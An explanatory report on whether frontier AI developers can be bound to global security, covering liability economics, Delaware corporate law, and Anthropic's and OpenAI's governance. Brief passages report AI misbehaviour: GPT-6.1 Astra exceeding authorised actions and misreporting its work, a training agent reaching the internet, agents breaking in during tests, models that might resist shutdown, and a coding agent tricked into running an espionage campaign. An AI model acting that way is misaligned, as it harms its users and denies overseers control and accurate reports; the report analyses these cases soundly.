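# Can AI companies be bound to global security? Legal and financial duties of frontier AI developers

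## What it means for an AI company to owe a duty of security

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Several US laws set the threshold for these models at 10^26 computing operations in training. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. In China, Moonshot AI and Alibaba lead a group of firms that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. A duty of security would require such a company to put preventing catastrophe ahead of its commercial interest when the two conflict.

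These companies matter to foreign ministries as well as to customers because they control a technology that governments regard as strategic and that hardly anyone else can make. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that about 90 per cent of frontier computing power is in two countries and that the cost of staying at the leading edge is growing two to three and a half times a year. Other governments buy access or go without. They worry about depending on foreign providers, a theme of *Sovereign AI* (2025), and AI companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and language models to the states that fear relying on them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls this "sovereignty-as-a-service". A decision in San Francisco about which safeguards to ship also affects people in Nairobi and Jakarta who have no vote over the company, no shares in it and no easy way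 to sue it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

Governments hold some of this power too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, without any contractual remedy. They had depended on both a company and its government, and could hold neither to account.

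### Which dangers count

"Global security" is best defined narrowly, as preventing the use of AI for mass killing, the loss of human control over AI systems, and the theft of the most dangerous models. Nobody could enforce a duty that covered almost everything AI touches. Job losses, copyright and everyday fraud are real problems, but they fall outside this definition. Most statutes use the term "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of mass death or very large damage from an AI system, and each statute sets its own threshold.

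The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 helps distinguish serious misuse from a threat to global security. A Chinese state-sponsored group tricked the company's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an attack on roughly thirty organisations, and got into a small number of them. This was serious misuse, but its aim was to steal data. The same skill used against a power grid or a hospital network would count as a threat to global security. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test are small-scale examples of loss of control, which Woodward and Rogoyski blame on people who failed to contain the agents. Their reading matters because a duty can only cover something that somebody could have done differently.

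Developers themselves acknowledge all of these dangers. Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it told investors that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons, that models could "resist shutdown", and that spies might take jobs at the company under false identities to get at its secrets. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some of the industry's warnings are publicity from firms eager for capital. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, pointed out in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, which gives its lawyers every reason to list whatever they can think of. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the opposite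 complaint, that the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot". The filing is therefore much better evidence that the company has foreseen a catastrophe than of how likely one is.

What one government wants for its national security may differ from what global security requires. The two aims coincide when a government wants its developers to guard their models against thieves. But a government may also want a model for military work on terms that the developer rejects, as in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, or may want to keep the model out of foreign hands. The June licence order shows how national and global security can conflict. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, though they concede that the exposure lies mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. If they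 are right, an order that protects one country's lead can leave its allies' hospitals and power companies worse defended. Doing what its home government asks therefore does not by itself fulfil a company's duty to anyone else.

### What "corporate duty" can mean

Arguments about AI companies often go wrong because they switch between three meanings of "duty": what directors owe the company, what the company legally owes outsiders, and what the company owes morally.

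Fiduciary duty requires directors to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh other interests. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A requirement to balance these does not in itself put preventing catastrophe first.

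A company's legal duties to outsiders come from statutes, contracts and the general law of negligence. Central to negligence law is the duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Statutes on frontier AI are recent and patchy. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, says the US federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, while states such as California have begun to require large developers to report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out how a developer tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when a test reaches a threshold.

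A company's moral duties may go well beyond what any court would enforce. If its managers know that a product could kill thousands of people in a country with no AI law, the lack of a law does not excuse them. But nobody can sue over a moral duty, and it binds the company only to the extent that managers feel obliged to honour it or fear losing the support of staff and customers.

### Six questions for any tool

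Company law, statutes, lawsuits, insurance and treaties all promise to bind developers, and they do it in such different ways that a common set of questions helps:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. To whom do they owe it?
3. What act does it require?
4. What triggers it?
5. Who can enforce it?
6. What does a breach cost?

An old shipping case shows what a clearly defined duty looks like. In 1932 a US court found that a tugboat's operator had breached its duty of care to the owners of the cargo by not carrying a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. Kierans and colleagues cite the case because the court based its reasoning on cost, since a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for want of one. The duty required the operator to carry a working radio whenever it took a tow. If it didn't, a cargo owner who suffered a loss could sue for roughly what the cargo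 was worth.

Now suppose that an AI model helps someone release a pathogen. The victims may live in forty countries and have no court that will hear them. Experts have not agreed on an equivalent of the radio. The trigger may be a laboratory test whose result only the company has seen. The damages may exceed everything the company owns, and that possibility starts to distort its choices long before any disaster.

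### When the disaster is bigger than the company

Let *p* be the probability of a disaster in a given year, *H* the harm it would do in dollars, and *V* the value of the company responsible. Then:

- society's expected loss per year is *p* × *H*;
- the company's expected loss per year is at most *p* × min(*V*, *H*), where "min" means the smaller of the two.

The smaller figure applies because a company's owners can lose no more than the value of the company. The table shows the calculation for a company worth $1 trillion and a 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster. Both numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true value of *p*.

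| Harm if the disaster happens (*H*) | Society's expected loss per year | Company's expected loss per year, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion |

Society should be willing to spend up to $50 billion a year to remove the risk of the $5 trillion disaster, but the company has no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion. The rest of the expected loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision and receive no compensation.

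The same gap between the benefit to society and the benefit to the company affects smaller decisions. A safety measure might cost $3 billion a year and cut the yearly risk of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. It would save society $5 billion a year in expected harm but save the company only $1 billion, so a company that considers only its own finances would reject it. The company has even less reason to pay for measures that would make a disaster less harmful without preventing it. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, reducing the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion is worth $30 billion a year to society but nothing to the company, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

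Lawyers and economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. It cannot pay all the damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liabilities have found strong evidence of this effect. That AI developers behave the same way is an inference from those industries. The same paper explains that such a company will not choose to buy insurance, because it would be paying to cover damages it would never have to pay itself. In the example above, an insurer covering the full $5 trillion would need at least $50 billion a year to break even, for a risk that costs the company $10 billion. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards frontier developers as judgment-proof and would therefore require them to insure. Insurance, a bond or a fund that a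 company must have in place before any harm occurs is called financial assurance.

A value of $1 trillion is realistic. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar securities, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its main rival, OpenAI, was valued at $1.25 trillion, according to a source quoted in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Valuations this large help because they give developers more reason to be careful. A start-up worth $1 billion would stand to lose only $10 million a year from the same risk, a thousandth of what a trillion-dollar developer would.

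A catastrophe, however, would destroy most of the company's market valuation, leaving cash and other assets to pay victims. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, by thezvi's reading of the accounts. Together that is less than 3 per cent of $5 trillion. The share sale has since raised more cash, but the company also owes around $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements over seven to ten years, and those suppliers would have claims too. Anthropic has also told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

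The formula ignores managers who would be horrified to cause a massacre whatever it did to the share price, and investors who own a slice of the entire economy and would lose far more than their stake in one developer. Both push towards more care. In the other direction, a company's expected loss can be lower than the formula's "at most", because the company loses its value only if somebody traces the disaster to it. No government could compensate for human extinction, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

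### What rivals do to the sum

The analysis so far has assumed that the company has no competitors. Suppose that removing the risk altogether costs $8 billion a year. A company that stands to lose $10 billion would pay and come out $2 billion ahead. Now suppose that the precautions also delay its next model, and some customers leave for a competitor. If the delay costs the company 0.2 per cent of its $1 trillion value each year, it cancels the $2 billion gain. If the delay costs more than that, the company loses money by taking the precautions, even if it fully accounts for the cost of its own ruin.

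The sacrifice may also do little for safety if a rival goes on to train an equally capable model without the precautions. Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach cannot remove, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It added that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the reputation of them all, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some of the harm from a careless company's accident would then fall on careful companies instead of on the company responsible.

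A developer that spends heavily on safeguards has to compete with rivals abroad, some of which release their model weights publicly. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI whose weights were scheduled for public release. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off, completed it six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

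Developers can take some precautions despite competition. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its employees have, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Giving evaluators access does little to reduce a developer's lead, but slowing down would reduce it a great deal. On thezvi's reading of the share filing, Anthropic will not slow down alone. Amodei instead asked for the developers to co-operate under a legal waiver from the US government. They may well need one, since competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.

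## What company directors may and must do about catastrophic risk

A developer that slows down alone loses sales, and with them profit that would have gone to its stockholders. Company law determines whether directors may choose to slow down anyway, and whether anyone can force them to. Directors' duties are set by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever it does business. For American developers that mostly means Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate.

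### What an ordinary board may do

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they make decisions. (Negligence law has a separate duty of care, which protects outsiders.) The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end.

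Read literally, that rule forbids a board from spending more on preventing a catastrophe than the company itself stands to lose. Judges rarely apply it so strictly. Delaware law separates the standard of conduct (what directors ought to do) from the standard of review (how closely a judge examines what they did). Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* uses a 2013 case to introduce the distinction. For most decisions, the standard of review is the business judgment rule, under which the judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a challenger rebuts that presumption, the decision stands, even if it turns out badly.

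A board that delays a model therefore needs only a plausible link to long-term value, which is easy to find because dangerous products lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar company with a 1 per cent yearly chance of ruin, the directors could justify spending $10 billion a year to remove that risk purely on the stockholders' behalf. They could defend spending $20 billion by explaining that they put the risk at 2 per cent, since a judge would not redo their estimate.

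Directors do have to justify such decisions as benefiting stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, whose controlling owners had said it protected a culture of community service, not the value of the stock. Judges review takeover defences more strictly than product launches, so the case is not an exact guide. Still, directors who sacrificed stockholders' interests to save strangers would risk losing in court if they said so, but would probably be safe if they cited the company's reputation.

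### What it must do

A director may not knowingly have the company seek profit by breaking the law, even if the profit exceeds the fine, because doing so is disloyal to the company. Leo Strine, then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, stated this rule in a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, and *City of Birmingham Retirement & Relief System v. Good* repeats it. Each new statute on frontier AI therefore also adds to what directors owe their own corporation. But the rule doesn't apply where no statute exists, and much of what a developer could do to endanger the public is still lawful.

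Directors also have a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill* explains why this duty is so hard to enforce. The business judgment rule protects only directors' decisions, but the test for neglect is just as lenient. Stockholders must prove that the directors acted in bad faith, either by utterly failing to set up any system for reporting problems to them or by setting one up and consciously ignoring it.

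An explosion killed 29 miners at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, Strine thought the claims were likely to survive a motion to dismiss but were not valuable enough to matter in an $8.5 billion merger. The stockholders would have had to prove that independent directors knew they were failing in their duty. He cited an earlier description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

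Oversight claims became more credible in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholders' suit go ahead over a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, in which three people died. Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors of Food and* recounts that the company recalled all its products, shut down production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Its board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, although food safety was the most important issue for a company that sold only ice cream. Courts now look at whether a company depends on a single line of business and whether regulators supervise it heavily, since both make it easier to infer that directors who neglected oversight acted in bad faith.

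Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The court found that the stockholders had adequately alleged a substantial likelihood of liability for most of the board, and JD Supra reports that the case settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, and the money went to Boeing because the stockholders had sued on its behalf. The victims' families had to bring their own claims.

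Directors may not be liable for even a grave safety failure if the company broke no law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to a software company. But the stockholders could not point to a law that the directors had let the company break, and poor reporting to the board did not amount to bad faith.

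A frontier developer's legal position is probably somewhere between Blue Bell's and SolarWinds'. Anthropic sells little except AI models, and its 93 pages of disclosed risks would make it hard for a director to plead ignorance. Alphabet, Google's parent, has many other businesses. Neither is supervised nearly as closely as aviation regulators supervise Boeing. The Caremark duty gives either board reason to set up a safety committee, ask for test results and keep minutes, and a sensible board will do so. But it does not require directors to act on the results in any particular way. A board that reads an alarming report, discusses it for an afternoon and approves the release has made a business decision, and the business judgment rule again protects it.

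### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit company became one in October 2025. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations. SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, an ordinary corporation registered in Texas. Moonshot AI and Alibaba are outside Delaware law.

Section 362 of Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. A benefit can be a reduction in harm, so preventing catastrophe would qualify. Section 365 requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and the named benefit, as Anthropic described to investors.

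The statute does not set weights or an order of priority for the interests directors must balance. Directors could put almost everything into safety or only a little and call either a balance. This discretion also lets them openly give up profit to benefit strangers without inventing a commercial reason, which removes the Craigslist problem.

The statute does much less for people outside the company. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects her interests. Someone whom an AI-designed pathogen might kill is plainly affected, so the board has to take her interests into account, but she cannot sue if it doesn't. The same subsection treats directors as having met their duties to stockholders if their decision was informed, they had no personal conflict of interest, and the decision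 was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Only stockholders can bring a case about the balance, and section 367 keeps out most of them. They need at least 2 per cent of the shares between them or, at a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the valuations in the previous section, this makes an enormous difference:

| Company | Value | 2 per cent of the shares | Stake needed to sue |
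| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, unlisted | $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Anthropic, listed | $1.1 trillion | $22 billion | $2 million |

Selling shares to the public exposed Anthropic's directors to far more potential plaintiffs, many of whom will care about the share price and not about catastrophic risk. Under the statute, these shareholders can sue the board for giving the public's interests too much weight as easily as for giving them too little.

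Even if a group of stockholders clears this hurdle and wins, the directors would usually pay nothing. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Delaware companies may exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, and most large ones do, but they may not exempt them for disloyalty. A company that wanted its directors to be financially liable for breaking its promise could reverse the section 365(c) rule in its charter.

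The reporting duty is also light. Section 366 requires a statement to stockholders at least every two years, covering the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts, and its own assessment of how well it did. The board chooses the standards, and outside certification and publication are optional. A developer could comply by adopting demanding objectives, having an independent body check its progress and publishing the results, or by sending only its stockholders a short, favorable assessment of itself.

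Delaware has changed its rules for public benefit corporations several times. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included a section on votes and buy-out rights for certain charter amendments and mergers. Stockholders then needed a two-thirds vote to abandon the form, but legislators repealed that protection in 2020, so an ordinary majority is now enough unless the charter requires more. Abandonment is a real risk, since SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, started as a public benefit corporation under Nevada law and dropped the status in 2024. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes this year's changes, which took effect on 1 August and did not affect the public-benefit sections.

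### The first test in court

For thirteen years, no Delaware judge ruled on what the balancing duty meant. The first ruling came on 29 July 2026, in a case about a cash shortage at MPower Financing, a student-loan company.

MPower was about to breach the terms of its debt, and two of its lenders offered $20 million. The deal would also convert debt into stock, raising the lenders' holding from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. A committee of independent directors hired advisers, checked the market for alternatives and approved the deal. Other stockholders sued, relying on the Revlon doctrine (named after a 1986 case), which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to get the best price reasonably available.

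Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that a public benefit corporation's directors have no duty to pursue only the best price, since that would contradict their duty to balance. Ervine (2026) notes in *Delaware Chancery* that Cook left open whether judges might still review such a sale more closely than an ordinary decision, by asking if the directors' balance fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not need to decide, because section 365(b) already protected the committee. According to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Cook read the phrase about ordinary, sound judgment as ruling out only corporate waste. Waste is roughly a deal so one-sided that no sensible person would agree to it, so directors can meet this standard very easily.

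This case is a limited guide for AI, because the stockholders had conceded that the committee was independent and complained only about money. Nobody argued that MPower had shortchanged students or the public. Courts have yet to decide a case in which directors inform themselves about a catastrophic risk and accept it for profit, but on this court's reasoning those directors would have a strong defence. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the interests, which is good legal advice but also shows how easily a board can comply.

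### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to handle longer tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product. In internal tests it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

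GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI had separately halted some work on its most capable models after a different model, an agent in training, reached the internet on 20 September.

Suppose first that OpenAI were an ordinary corporation and a stockholder sued to force it to release an agent that misreports its own work. The claim would belong to the company, so she would have to ask the board to sue or show that too many directors were unfit to consider the request. The business judgment rule would then protect the board's decision to wait, since such an agent is a bad product and a company selling it to businesses has good commercial reasons to delay. Her suit would fail unless the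 directors had a personal stake in the delay, such as shares in a rival, which might give her a case.

OpenAI is safer still because it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could cite the danger to the public as a reason in its own right. An investor would need $25 billion of stock to challenge how the directors balanced shareholders' interests against the public's, so only a handful could sue. However, Section 365(b) protects directors, and press accounts attribute the decision to the company and its safety staff without mentioning a board vote. If executives made the choice alone, they would have to rely on more general rules, though it is hard to imagine a court ordering a software company to release a model that its own safety staff had rejected.

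If OpenAI instead saw the same results and planned to release the model anyway, a worried stockholder would be in no better position. Careful testing would, perversely, make the release easier to defend in court. In an ordinary corporation, the directors would cite the tests to show that they were informed and give the expected revenue as their reason. In a public benefit corporation, they would use the same evidence to claim protection under section 365(b).

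Directors would be disloyal, however, if they knowingly approved a release that would break a statute. They could also face a Caremark suit if the board never heard about the tests because it had no system for reporting them, but such a suit normally follows a disaster and seeks money for the company. A member of the public could not use either claim to stop the launch. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors, could have intervened, but its power to control the company doesn't give outsiders a right to sue.

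### Whose money is it?

The economist Milton Friedman would probably not have objected to what OpenAI did. In his 1970 New York Times Magazine essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, he argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should generally make them as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. This allows good works that pay off for the company in the long run. Friedman objected to executives who go further, for example by cutting pollution more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies. He argued that they are spending money that belongs to owners, customers or workers. In effect, they tax these people and decide how to use the proceeds, although nobody elected them and running a business gives them no special knowledge of what society needs. He thought owners who care about pollution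 could spend their own dividends on reducing it.

Friedman's point about elections is a strong one here, and Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with a few people making these decisions. But Friedman's division of labour relies on government to write rules that deal with the harm, and for frontier AI most of those rules are new or missing. Waiting for them is also a decision that an unelected executive makes on other people's behalf.

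In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales disputed the idea that shareholders can simply use their dividends to do good. They argued that many shareholders care about things besides money, and that donating dividends works when someone else can do the same good equally well. Often, though, the company can prevent a harm far more cheaply than its owners can repair it afterwards. For example, owners of a retailer that sells high-capacity gun magazines who dread mass shootings would do better to stop the sales than to donate the profits to gun control. Hart and Zingales wanted companies to let shareholders vote on such questions. Their argument applies even more strongly to a dangerous AI model, because no donation can recall model weights once people have downloaded them.

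Shareholders could vote for a safety measure even if it lowers the company's profit. The measure discussed earlier would save society $5 billion a year but leave a trillion-dollar company $2 billion a year worse off. Someone with $100,000 of the stock owns a ten-millionth of the company, so her share of the net cost is $200 a year. She may well be willing to pay that to spare other people billions in expected harm. It is uncertain whether real investors would vote that way. Fund managers cast many of the votes, and a founder with special shares can outvote everyone else.

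Diversified owners have a more selfish reason to want the measure. A pension fund with shares in every large company also owns part of the hospitals, banks and factories that a catastrophe would wreck. If the measure saves the fund's other holdings more than $2 billion a year in total, the fund gains overall. It also loses less if a delay sends customers to a rival, because it owns part of the rival too. A serious flaw in this argument is that it counts harm only when it affects somebody's portfolio, so it barely counts harm to a village in a poor country.

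James McRitchie, an investor and campaigner, sued Meta's directors, making the case for diversified owners. *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024) reports that The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit, supported him, and that the suit rested on the view that directors fail most stockholders by considering only their interests in the one company. The court dismissed the suit in April 2024. Morris James' *Chancery Rejects Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claim Based On Diversified Investor Model* describes Delaware law as following a "single-firm model", under which directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on an equally settled point, that boards may choose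 to reduce the harm their companies do to others even though nobody can compel them to.

Owners who want to bind directors to limit catastrophic risk can do so in the company's charter. The Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) discusses several ways to write such limits, including a clause that narrows the company's purpose and one that restricts the powers of the company or its directors. A developer could adopt a clause forbidding the release of any model that fails a named test. Stockholders could then ask a court to block a release that breached the clause, without having to argue about how the directors balanced competing interests. The board and a majority of the voting stock could normally remove the clause.

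## Who controls the decision to slow down

A safety clause in a company's charter lasts only while the board and a majority of the votes support it, so its survival depends largely on who chooses the directors and who casts the votes. At most listed companies, the stockholders do both. Anthropic has divided these powers between a trust and its founders, and OpenAI lets a charity choose its directors. Anthropic has also promised to pay suppliers of computing power enormous sums, most of which it will owe whether or not its next model is safe.

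### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offering covered about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. Six technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, invested another $26 billion privately.

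The public bought Class A shares, one of five classes that Anthropic describes in its registration statement:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Ordinary matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote between all holders | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | Ordinary matters, always with 50.1% of the vote | No |
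| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders control the Class F share, because each founder has one vote on how to use it. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Four people with about a twentieth of the stock can therefore outvote everyone else on ordinary matters, and selling more shares to the public does not dilute their control. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure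 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

### Who elects the seven directors

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal, and the general stockholders elect the other three. The filing's cover page says that the trust's directors make up "a majority" and that the Class F share carries a vote on the rest. Founder LLC has 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so it decides the other three seats however the public votes. Ewan Kingston, a business ethicist, dates the trust's majority to April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

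One of the trust's four seats may be less secure than the others. The cover page says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to fill them, and thezvi describes one as "trickier". Four is the smallest majority on a board of seven, so if the trust lost its free choice over one seat, it could no longer be sure of winning a board vote.

The trust has five seats, one of them empty, for trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. thezvi thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. That describes their careers reasonably well,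 though their main job is to pick directors, which doesn't require them to judge a model's test results themselves.

The trustees cannot stop a launch or dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing expressly denies them authority over strategy or daily management. If Amodei wanted to release a model that they thought dangerous, they would have to:

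1. learn about the danger in time;
2. persuade their four directors to vote against the release, or replace those who refused;
3. rely on the new majority to order a delay or appoint a different chief executive.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee could shorten the first step if it sees test results before a launch and takes alarming ones to the trustees.

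The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to thezvi. Employees' Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most say. This makes employees somewhat less likely to vote down the trust to protect their own wealth. But they also built the model in question, and might well believe that the trustees have misjudged it.

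A charter change normally needs approval from both the board and a majority of the votes, so neither the trust nor the founders could easily drop the company's public-benefit status alone. If they agreed to drop it, the public, with 49.9 per cent of the votes, could not stop them unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

After the founders leave, the trust will hold the most power in the company. The employees' class ends with the Class F share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes it hard for an outsider to take over the board in one election.

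People outside the company, including those a model might kill, have no way to make the trustees act. They cannot sue the trustees, just as they cannot sue the directors. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 as a Delaware purpose trust, which has a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Lawyers who worked on it said at the time that the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough.

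### OpenAI's promises to two states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under its control to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove all the corporation's directors and took a stake of about 26 per cent. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors held the rest.

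A charity cannot hand over its assets as it likes. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. Those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had spent more than a year looking into the plan. Both let it go ahead after OpenAI made commitments. Delaware recorded them in a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding.

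Under one commitment, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This goes further than Delaware's public-benefit statute, which lets directors balance those financial interests against other considerations.

OpenAI also promised that the Foundation's safety and security committee could require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. He sits on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.

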